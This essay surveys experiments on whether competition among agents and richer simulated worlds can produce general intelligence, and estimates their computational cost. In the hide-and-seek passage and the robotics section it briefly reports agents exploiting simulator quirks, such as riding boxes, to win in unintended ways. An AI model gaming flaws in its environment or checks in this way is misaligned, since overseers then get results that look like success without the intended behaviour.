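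The agents learned to duck, tackle and block with their arms. One kicker swayed from side to side to fool the goalkeeper, and one wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. Nobody had rewarded these moves. Agents that kept receiving points for simpler behavior did worse. Some wrestlers, for example, only learned to stand and move to the middle of the ring.

The claim depends heavily on what "complex" means, and Bansal and colleagues judged the complexity of the behaviour by watching it, with no measure of it. The rules are simple, but the world also includes gravity, friction and a jointed body that is hard to balance, all of which the designers supplied.

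In one test, researchers put an agent trained to wrestle in a wind it had never felt and counted how many time steps it stayed up, to a maximum of 500. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest it lasted 123, against 95. The skill carried over, but wrestling is practice at staying upright while being pushed, which the walking agent had never had.

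### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game's 240 time steps. After that, the hiders gain a point at each step when all of them are out of sight and lose one when any of them is visible. The seekers get the opposite score, and neither team earns points for touching a box.

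The two teams went through six strategies.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Few |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| Seekers use a ramp to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps out of reach and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
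| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth depends on a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent push itself even when it is off the ground. If the agent holds the box it is standing on, the box moves too. OpenAI notes in its summary that agents often exploit an environment in ways its builders didn't intend.

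Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills were useful for anything else. They gave the agents five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of object, let them train further, and compared them with untrained networks and with agents that had earlier been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and moving boxes to marked places. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight.

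The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. These agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned the task slightly more slowly than a network that had never built anything, and ended with the same score. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' building skill was tied to the game in which they had learned it. They also tested agents from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. Agents from later stages were better at remembering and finding their way, but agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as the rest on the building tasks.

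Another of their experiments is more relevant to whether other agents are enough. They kept the game and the learning method the same but simplified the world.

| Players on each team | Boxes | Walls | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varying shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varying shapes | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varying shapes | None | 2 |
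| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | 2 |

With walls in random places, a single hider and a single seeker were enough to produce all six strategies. Without walls, larger teams developed four strategies, and one hider against one seeker developed only two, though more training might have added a strategy or two. So extra agents helped in the bare world but didn't fully make up for the missing walls. Walls take almost no computation to simulate, so this supports Christiano's view that the world need not take much computation.

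Baker and colleagues thought that even the full game was "inherently bounded" and would probably never produce strategies beyond the six. In one of the variations they tried, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, and walled them in. Other groups, including DeepMind with XLand, went on to vary the worlds themselves.

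### More agents in the same world

Shah gave Neural MMO as an example of a world that was nowhere near complex enough. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) presented it as a small-scale imitation of life on Earth. Agents move around a map of grass, forest, water and stone. They eat in the forest, where food runs out and grows back slowly, and drink beside the water. They can also attack one another in three ways. Their only reward is one point for each time step they stay alive.

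The researchers trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them. They then put agents from two experiments into the same world to see which lived longer, because comparing lifespans from the original worlds would have been unfair to agents that had faced many good competitors. The agents trained in the more crowded world always lived longer. On a fixed map, crowding also made agents explore more of the territory, since food was easier to find away from the others.

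The tournaments don't fully isolate the effect of the number of agents. One neural network controlled all the agents in the 16-agent world, while eight networks that learned separately controlled those in the 128-agent world, so the winners had met more kinds of opponent as well as more opponents. Every test also took place inside Neural MMO, so the tournaments could show only that crowding made agents better in that environment.

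Suarez and colleagues didn't think other agents were enough on their own. They wrote that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", and compared the jungle with the desert, where fewer species evolve. They imitated online role-playing games because those games were already known to keep large numbers of people busy for hundreds of hours.

Later versions made the world richer. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) made the game's systems adjustable so that researchers could study exploration and skill learning in populations of different sizes. The competition described in *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) had 128 agents in 16 teams. That was as many agents as in the largest world of 2019, although the software could by then handle more than a thousand. The agents could now trade, use equipment, train eight skills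 and fight computer-controlled characters.

### Evolution without a score

All of these agents learned from rewards. A group led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute removed the reward and left only birth, mutation and death (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*). This setup is closer to what Christiano and Cotra had in mind.

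Their world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with land and water, and it has held more than 60,000 agents at once. Each agent has its own small neural network, with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. To stay alive, it needs water, energy and biomass, which represents the material bodies are made of. An agent that has collected enough can copy itself, with small random changes to the network. In some runs, agents can also kill one another and eat the remains.

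On a map with sea on one side and land on the other, agents that could sense only their own square multiplied in the water, wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there. Because the total biomass is fixed, each death moved some of it out of the others' reach, which eventually led to disaster. In one run the last agent died after about 185,000 time steps. Agents with a simple compass began the same way, but some of their descendants learned to walk inland, eat the biomass the dead had left and return to the water. This happened in every run on grids of 256 by 256 or larger, but less reliably on smaller grids, where the population was more likely to die out first.

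In a way this is good evidence for Christiano. Other agents, though dead, created both the problem and the opportunity, and the world needed only a few rules about water and food. But the shape of the land mattered too. On an island, walking straight east or west always leads back to water. No such rule works around a lake, where two of the four populations with a compass died out.

Agents that could see the squares around them moved less and ate more than agents that couldn't, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed something. All of these measurements were made in the worlds where the agents evolved, so they don't show whether any of the behaviour would help elsewhere. An agent without memory can't carry much from one situation to another anyway.

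These runs test the assumption that brains use most of the computation. Even if 60,000 agents with the largest networks lived through all two million time steps, their brains would need only about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The graphics processor could in theory do that in about six seconds, but the largest runs took ten hours. The chip spent some of the extra time fetching the numbers for tens of thousands of separate networks, so we can't attribute all of it to simulating the world. Still, the brains' arithmetic clearly didn't make the runs slow.

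In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Walsman explained that larger populations survive better partly because early bad luck is less likely to wipe them out. He would like to know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus, and whether a small but well-designed world would be enough, but he said nobody knows yet.

### Programs that fight in memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a programming game from 1984 that has no bodies or landscape. Short programs share a computer memory of about 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. Each tries to make the others crash, for example by writing an illegal instruction where a rival is about to read. Programs can copy themselves, search for enemies and rewrite their own code.

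A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, mutated existing programs, the computer ran the battles, and the search kept the winners. Each round produced a champion, and the next round searched for a program that could beat all the champions so far.

In the game Core War, evolving programs against a single opponent produced specialists. Researchers did this separately for each of 294 human-written programs. For 96% of these opponents, at least one evolved program could win or tie, but the average evolved program could beat or tie with only 28%. When the researchers ran many rounds against a growing list of past champions, the programs became steadily better against human-written opponents they hadn't met in training, and one beat 80% of them. Competition therefore produced a more general skill, but it was tested only in Core War.

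Programs from 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compared this with the way eyes evolved independently in insects and mammals. The tendency was weak and showed up only when they pooled many runs. It suggests that the champions were slowly approaching a good all-round way to play Core War, which would mean that competition was narrowing the range of behaviour.

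Core War can in principle run any computation, so its rules barely limit how clever a program could be. But the most successful programs generally ran many processes at once, because a rival then has to stop all of them. Being able to prove theorems as well would not help a program win more battles. Core War is a small example of Ngo's worry that an environment can allow intelligence without rewarding it.

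### Going round in circles

The war game described earlier showed that a population can keep changing without improving. Rock-paper-scissors shows why, and also what a remedy can achieve.

Suppose each new player in rock-paper-scissors trains only against the latest one. The first plays rock, so the second learns paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again. Even after a thousand generations, the players are no better than the first, but a researcher who measured progress by testing each player against its predecessor would see the new player win every time.

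Now suppose each new player trains against all the earlier ones, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It chooses the move with the highest total score, and if two moves tie, it chooses the one its predecessor didn't play.

| Earlier players | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | New player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1 rock, 1 paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
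| 1 rock, 2 paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 2 scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 | Scissors |
| 1 rock, 2 paper, 3 scissors | 1 | −2 | 1 | Rock |

The choices change more slowly, and the newest player's advantage shrinks from one point per game in the first row to one point per six games in the last. As the list grows, the three moves become about equally common. Someone who picks at random from such a list can't be beaten on average, so the players have nothing more to learn from rock-paper-scissors.

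Training against old opponents also reduces cycling in richer games. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three programs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Training against the last ten champions instead of only the latest reduced the number of these sets by 77%. Bansal and colleagues trained humanoid wrestlers, and those that trained only against the newest opponent won 25% of their matches against agents trained in other ways. Wrestlers whose opponents came from the more recent half of training won 63%. Opponents from the whole of training were less useful, probably because the earliest humanoids fell over.

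A population can also lose its variety. If nearly everyone plays rock, paper spreads until it is the only move left, and nothing can exploit it until a mutation brings scissors back. For a neural network, the lost strategy may have taken millions of games to learn. Bansal and colleagues found that agents that trained together for very long became good at beating each other but did badly against unfamiliar opponents. Training three separate networks together helped the humanoids but made little difference to the four-legged agents. Kumar and colleagues kept variety by sorting programs by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. A program competed only with others in its group, so an unusual one could survive long enough to lead to something better. Without this sorting, the search did markedly worse.

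DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained in a league, where current agents play against many old ones and against specialists trained to find their weaknesses. Such methods need extra computation. If every new champion has to face all its predecessors, 100 champions require 4,950 pairings, compared with 99 when each faces only the one before. Most researchers instead pick a few old opponents at random, which takes far less computation, but they still have to run old agents that no longer learn.

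Varied populations take more experience to train because separate networks can't learn from each other's experience. Suarez and colleagues found that the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of networks, so they let up to 16 agents share one. Baker and colleagues also got all six hide-and-seek strategies when each agent had its own network, but needed more games. In anything smaller than a full simulated ecosystem, old opponents and separate networks require additional computation, but they seem to be what keeps the competition useful.

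### Language models that train against themselves

In this research, the agents that applied their training to the least similar tasks were ones that already knew a great deal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation. The models then took eight tests, mostly of mathematics, with some science and general knowledge. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had not trained on any problems of that kind. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

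Training was surprisingly brief, at 400 steps with 128 samples each, but it was fragile. The model wrote out its reasoning before every move, and its only feedback was the game's result, which depended partly on luck or on who went first. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the result for each role in each game and subtracted it. If the player who starts at noughts and crosses averages 0.4 points, a win counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, the model began producing empty reasoning after about 200 steps.

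Liu and colleagues found that the model showed three habits in both the games and the mathematics: working through cases one at a time, calculating expected values and looking for patterns. Poker practice can plausibly encourage these habits. But three-card poker contains no geometry or algebra, and on its own it raised the average to 43.4%, nearly as much as all three games together. The model must have learned its mathematics from the text it had read before, and it seems to have learned from poker to use that knowledge more carefully. The gains varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 points.

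*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, gives the model a different kind of opponent, with one copy of the model setting programming puzzles and another solving them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. The solver earns a point for being right. The setter earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. The setter therefore does best with puzzles that the solver can only just manage, earning 0.75 for one solved in two attempts out of eight but 0.25 for one solved in six out of eight.

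Two models with about 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics after training only on these puzzles about code. Models that other researchers had trained on programming problems chosen by people gained 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Among those that started as specialists in code, the smallest improved by 5.7 points overall and the largest by 13.2.

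The "zero" in the title refers to the training problems. The models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, and it makes sense that the ones that started with more could get more out of setting themselves puzzles. Zhao and colleagues did avoid one limit of the other experiments, because the setter can keep inventing new puzzles instead of playing a fixed game. But the setter also writes part of the environment, using what it has learned about programming from people, so this goes beyond adding a rival to a simple world.

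### Whether other agents are enough

The agents that started untrained learned skills that worked in their own games and in a few closely related tasks. Those that improved at something very different had started as language models. A randomly initialised network would also learn noughts and crosses by playing itself, but nobody would expect it to do better in a mathematics exam afterwards. The language-model results are therefore good evidence that competition can improve a system that already has general abilities, but they provide little evidence about whether competition in a crude world could have created those abilities.

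The other agents' poor transfer is only weak evidence that competition in a simple world couldn't produce general intelligence. Reaching the fourth strategy in hide-and-seek took 34 hours and about 32 billion time steps, with a network of 1.6 million parameters. That is roughly 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least 22 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Christiano didn't claim that an experiment of that size would produce general intelligence, and even a worm's lineage went through far more selection than these agents did.

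The experiments count more heavily against the claim that putting agents together is sufficient. In hide-and-seek, removing the walls cut the arms race short even though the agents had just as much reason to compete, and Neural MMO needed more for its agents to do. Additions such as walls, tools and trade required hardly any computation, so these results don't show that a good world has to take much computation. But a person had to think of each addition, and every one of these arms races so far has depended on someone choosing a suitable world.

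## Experiments that vary the richness of the world

Other researchers have kept the learning method fixed and changed the world instead. A world can be made richer by adding variety, such as new layouts, goals or rules, or by simulating physics more accurately. Adding variety usually takes little computation, since a program can easily rearrange the walls of a maze, but physical detail can take an enormous amount, as in the example of the nematodes' mud. The computation needed for a rich world therefore depends on whether agents need variety or physical detail.

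### Learning a game or memorising its levels

An agent trained on a few fixed levels of a game may learn to play only those levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety prevents this. They wrote Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in the style of old arcade games, in which a program generates each level at random. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and then tested them on new levels. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on the new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on.

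In another test, agents played a fixed sequence of levels and went back to the first one whenever they failed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers switched to random levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about how to play.

In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised agents' scores on the levels they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a large training set acts as a curriculum, since what an agent learns on one level helps it with the next.

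These results are about variety, because Procgen has very little physics and its images are only 64 pixels across. One processor core can run thousands of steps a second, including drawing the images. A full training run used about 24 hours on a graphics processor and 60 hours on ordinary processor cores. A graphics processor can do hundreds of times as much arithmetic per hour as a core, so the agent probably accounted for nearly all the computation, as Cotra assumed. The researchers trained a separate agent for each game, so ten thousand levels taught an agent to play only one game well, which is far from general intelligence.

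### Harder ground

Evolving bodies on different terrain shows what physical surroundings can select for when no other agents are present. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) started each run with 576 simulated bodies, each with a round head and jointed limbs. An untrained neural network learned to control each body by reinforcement learning. The computer then repeatedly picked four bodies, copied the one that had done best, and changed the copy slightly, for example by adding a limb or loosening a joint. The copy learned from scratch. A run tried about 4,000 bodies, with five million steps of practice each, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

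Each body evolved in one of three worlds: flat ground, rough ground with random hills, steps and rubble, or the same rough ground with a box to push to a target. Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each world and trained them on eight test tasks, such as patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies from the world with the box did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without a box did better than those from flat ground on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but were no better at handling objects. The differences grew when the bodies had only a fifth as much practice. Later generations also learned faster than earlier ones, although the computer had selected them only for their final scores.

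Only the body carried over to the new tasks, since each network started again from nothing. Bodies in the box world had evolved arms that reached forward, which would help any network push a box. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about minds, but it bears on Lin's complaint that Cotra's estimate leaves out bodies. It suggests that a fairly small search can find bodies that make learning easier, provided there is something for them to do in the world. The three worlds differed in terrain and task but used the same kind of physics, so this too is mainly evidence that variety matters. The variety would have been useless, though, if the simulator had not computed what happens when a foot lands on rubble.

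In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2019) tested whether it matters how an agent reaches a hard world. They took five obstacle courses that their program, POET, had invented and solved, and trained new robots directly on each one. A robot needed 230 points to pass, but the best of 25 attempts, five per course, scored 39.6. A robot lost 100 points if it fell, so the new robots learned to walk up to the first dangerous obstacle and stand still.

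The researchers then tried an ordinary curriculum, in which a robot started on flat ground and moved through gradually harder courses towards the target, with as much training as POET. This often worked for the easiest of three grades of target but not for the harder two. POET's robots had taken detours through other courses, which in Ngo's terms gave them a way out of valleys where they had got stuck. The comparison favours POET, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. A fairer test would also include courses that somebody else had designed.

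POET's worlds took little computation, but its robots' brains took far less. Each brain was a network with about 2,800 adjustable numbers, so choosing an action took some 6,000 FLOP, or a few millionths of a second on one processor core. A run lasted ten days on 256 cores and included roughly a quarter of a billion attempts at a course, or almost a second of core time per attempt. Even if every attempt had lasted 2,000 steps, the network would have used only about 1% of that time. Most of the rest presumably went on simulating the robot's body and the ground. As in the calculation for worms, even a crude world took much more computation than a small brain.

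### Very many tasks in one simple physics

DeepMind's XLand took variety much further. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built tasks by combining a landscape, a set of goals and up to two other players. The landscapes consist of tiles and ramps, with loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while the opponent is out of sight. There are more than 10¹⁶ possible landscapes of nine by nine tiles, and more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. In every game, solid objects fall, roll and collide according to the same few rules.

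Most of these tasks are useless to any particular agent because they are too easy or too hard. The program therefore tested each new task before using it. It kept the task only if the agent seldom did very well but usually did better than a player making random moves, and if the random player did badly. When the researchers removed this filter, performance on the tasks that agents found hardest fell by about 65%.

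The final agent had practised on 700,000 games and could play capture the flag, which was not one of them. It scored on every test task that a person could have solved, though it only had to meet the goal for one moment in a two-minute game to score. In one test, the researchers put the agent below a ledge with no ramp, which never happened in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledged that the throwing may have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of moving things around when nothing else worked.

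The XLand results can't show how much of this came from variety and how much from other agents. As training went on, the filter selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, and the agent's lead over earlier agents was largest in competitive games.

Its successor allowed a cleaner comparison. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) gave every task its own rules for what happens when objects come near each other. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some or all of the rules could be hidden, so the agent, called AdA, had to find them by experiment. It got several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. There were more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

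The team tested AdA and human players on 30 new tasks designed by hand. Both improved from one try to the next, and AdA improved about as quickly as the people, although the people complained of lag. In one task, the player had to use a third object to push two others together, because touching either of those two destroyed it. People solved this task, but AdA failed. Using one object to move another was extremely rare in AdA's training, which suggests that even this much variety left AdA dependent on what the training tasks contained.

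Two of the team's experiments changed the world while keeping the agent's design the same. In one, they compared a pool of 200 million tasks with a pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool did better, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. In the other, they compared 4,000 varied landscapes with a single empty room. To keep the number of tasks about the same, they created 5,000 different starting positions for the objects in the room, and both versions used the same 50,000 games.

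| Training world | Effect of using a larger network |
|---|---|
| Empty room with 5,000 starting positions | Scores rose up to 42 million parameters, then fell |
| 4,000 varied landscapes | Scores were still rising at 75 million parameters |

If this result holds up, devoting more computation to brains stops helping once the world is too simple for them, which matters for any attempt to reach general intelligence by brute force. But the evidence is thin. The fall in the empty room depends on a single larger network, of 57 million parameters. The two groups of agents also started by imitating different teachers, and the researchers tested each group only on its own kind of task.

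As in hide-and-seek, the walls and slopes that made the difference needed hardly any computation and obeyed the same physics as the empty room. The team suggested that other agents might make a world's complexity unlimited, but this experiment didn't test that.

The largest version of AdA's network used about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to choose an action and acted 7.5 times per second of game time, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is a little under half the capacity of a computer that runs Minecraft, so Cotra's impression that game-playing programs and game engines need similar amounts of compute was about right here. A large enough network would have needed more compute than the game engine, as she expected.

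### Worlds that a neural network generates

People wrote the rules of all these worlds. A world model is a neural network that learns rules from recordings and can then stand in for a simulator. One common way of building and using one works like this:

1. One network compresses each frame of a recording into a much shorter list of numbers.
2. A second network receives the earlier frames and the action that the player took, and predicts the next frame. Training adjusts it to make its errors smaller.
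3. An agent chooses an action, and the second network generates what the agent sees next.
4. The agent chooses again, and a further part of the system predicts the reward, so the agent can practise without the original game running at all.

Experienced Minecraft players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented Dreamer, the first program to learn to do this from scratch without human data or a special curriculum. Dreamer built its world model from its own play and needed up to 100 million steps in the real game. Its successor, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from recordings alone and practised entirely inside its world model. It also found diamonds and did better than agents trained only to imitate the recordings, which suggests that practice in a learned world can teach an agent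 more than imitating the recordings does.

Both programs still depended on Minecraft, which people designed. With a world model, developers don't have to write a simulator, but the model needs an existing world to copy. They could use video of the real world, which already contains fire, water and hands, but this would build in knowledge from our world rather than rerun evolution from nothing.

Genie 3 can generate the widest variety of worlds from a description. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025), the model generates 24 frames a second in response to the user's movements. The scene stays largely consistent for a few minutes, and the model can recall what something looked like about a minute after it went out of view. Its predecessor managed 10 to 20 seconds at lower resolution, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create*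 (2025). The same technology now runs Project Genie, an experimental prototype for making and exploring such worlds (Google DeepMind, *Create your own worlds*).

A few minutes in one of Genie 3's worlds is long enough for an agent to practise finding a door, but far too short for a task like an ape's return to a fig tree the next day. Small errors accumulate because each new frame depends on the ones before it. The SIMA Team reported that SIMA 2 can improve in these worlds from its own experience alone, but the agent's memory is also short because it has to respond quickly. Neither the world nor the agent could support the long-range planning that an animal needs to prepare for winter.

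World models have also so far been better at generating scenery than other agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that accurately modelling several independent agents in a shared world was still an unsolved research problem. Adding a rival to an ordinary simulator requires a body and a second network to control it. A world model would also have to generate what each agent sees and keep the views consistent, so that a stone thrown in one agent's view arrives in the other's. Christiano's claim that other organisms require nothing extra therefore doesn't carry over easily to world models.

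They also take a lot of computation to run. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave no figure for Genie 3, but a rough estimate is possible for the Minecraft model. The network that predicts the next frame has 1.6 billion parameters and represents each frame as 256 patches. If each patch passes through the network once, a frame takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Minecraft updates 20 times a second, so a second of play takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, roughly 30 times what a computer running the real game can do in that time. Even so, the model can take into account only the last 192 frames, or about ten seconds of play.

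Cotra's assumption that environments take little compute is therefore less safe when the environment is itself a large neural network. Running it may take as much compute as running the agent, or more if it has to generate 24 detailed frames for every one or two decisions the agent makes. Doubling the total compute would be a small change compared with the uncertainty in Cotra's estimate, but it matters a good deal to a company paying for a training run.

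The difference is larger across a whole simulated evolution. If each animal had its own learned world running at 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the worlds of about 600 billion animals would need as much computation as all the brains in Cotra's estimate. With the simpler worlds considered earlier, it would take 10¹⁴ animals. The birds and mammals alive today might number close to 600 billion. Still, one learned world would need less than 2% of the computation of one human brain at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so her assumption holds for a modest number of large-brained agents. Developers also have no reason to use a learned world where a few lines of code would be enough.

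### From simulation to real robots

Robots provide a practical test of Christiano's premise that invented physics would do about as well as real physics. Developers train a controller in simulation and then run it on a real robot, where it often fails. Simulators get friction, motor delays and the softness of a rubber fingertip slightly wrong, and the controller can learn to depend on these errors, just as OpenAI's seekers learned to ride on boxes.

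One solution is to make the simulator more accurate. Another is domain randomisation, in which the developer varies the friction, weights, sizes and delays between practice sessions so that the controller can't rely on particular values. If the variations cover a wide enough range, the real world may fall within it. A controller with a memory can also learn to work out what kind of world it is in from the first few seconds, much as AdA learned to discover hidden rules.

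In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The real hand reached a median of 13 positions in a row before failing, compared with zero when its controller was trained without the random variations. Variety had in effect replaced physical accuracy, but it required much more training. Reaching a similar standard in simulation took about 100 years of simulated practice with the variations and about three years without them.

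A 2020 experiment at ETH Zurich makes an even better case for simplified physics. Researchers trained a four-legged robot on simulated ground that was uneven but always hard. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, none of which the simulator contained. For walking, at least, Christiano seems to be right that an animal can learn what it needs from a world that lacks most of the detail of the real one.

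The simulators in these experiments still used real mechanics, with gravity, solid bodies and contact forces, and the developers chose ranges for the unknown quantities that were likely to include the true ones. The Zurich group also used measurements of how the real robot's motors responded. Simulator errors matter more at higher speeds, and the developers of a drone that beat champion human pilots in 2023 corrected their simulator with data from real flights. Christiano's "random complicated dynamics" would depart much further from reality, and we can't tell from these results whether that would work.

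They also concern skilled movement more than reasoning. When OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, a conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network only had to turn them. Learning to use a new material is a different problem. A simulator can vary the hardness and weight of a stone in every session, but an agent can't discover that a broken stone can cut if the simulated stones never break.

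## How today's leading AI systems got their training environments

The developers of today's leading AI systems trained neural networks on an enormous amount of material that people had produced, without ever simulating a world in which intelligence could evolve. They only later began building environments for those networks to act in.

### Text in place of a world

A language model starts as a network full of random numbers. The developer feeds it a passage, hides the next word, and adjusts the numbers so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions the network predicts text very well.

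Suppose a network has to predict the next word after "He struck the flint until a flake came off, with an edge sharp enough to". "Cut" and "scrape" are good guesses, and "drink" is a bad one. A network that has learned something about stones will make smaller errors here than one that has learned only which words are common. The developer doesn't have to simulate the stones, because people have broken real ones and written about it.

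A model that learns to imitate human writing benefits from two very long searches without repeating either. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection produced brains that could learn how materials such as flint behave. People then experimented for thousands of years, kept what worked and wrote some of it down. Training on this text lets a developer avoid nearly all the computation needed to run an environment. A trillion words of English take up about six terabytes, which fits on one hard disk, and reading them from the disk takes almost no computation.

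Programs that learned in simulators beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that these programs never got from closed problems, with a single exactly defined reward, to the open-ended problems of the real world. (David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.) Models trained on human data did much better because the data contained examples of a huge variety of tasks, more than anyone had managed to write into a simulator.

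In one sense, other agents supplied all the richness of this training material, since even a geology textbook records what people noticed about rocks. But those people lived among real rocks, so we can't infer from the success of training on text how much of its richness came from society and how much from the physical world.

### Learning from a fixed record

A child who hits a nut too softly sees that it hasn't cracked and hits it harder, but a model that has only read about cracking nuts never gets to try something the writers didn't and see what happens. Stored text also doesn't become more difficult as the model improves, whereas a rival does.

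Silver and Sutton made this objection. They thought developers had already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon would, and that imitation can't produce theorems or technologies nobody has thought of yet. Their favourite example of an alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking program to identify which ones worked.

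They also imagined a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which would explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. More text from the same period wouldn't correct the model. It would have to make predictions and see them fail. This is a persuasive argument about discovery, but people 5,000 years ago had general intelligence too, so imitating them might still be enough to produce general intelligence.

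Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from the measured consequences of their actions, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They mention an argument that even a single reward of this kind might produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. Christiano's argument about reproductive success has the same form, and both need a complex environment. The real world is complex enough, but an agent that gives fitness advice has to wait weeks to learn whether the advice worked. Shulman and Bostrom saw the same drawback in evolving robots.

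One reply, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which measurements should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. AlphaProof didn't have this problem because a proof is either valid or not. The reply adds that language can be live experience too, since a person talking to an agent can correct it or tell it something new.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, gives a different reason for doubt in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that trial and error works for language models only where the underlying model already knows the field well and a program can check the answers exactly. If so, experience can extend what a model learned from human data but can't replace it. AlphaProof is consistent with this, since it began with human proofs.

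### Why a fixed dataset runs out

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to turn the objection to fixed data into something close to a proof. They imagined an observer watching a system that produces a sequence of things, such as designs for aircraft, and trying to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error on item T after studying everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

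- **Novelty:** whenever the observer stops studying, some later item will always be harder to predict than any given one. For every T after t there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** studying more of the sequence always helps. If t′ is later than t, and both come before T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

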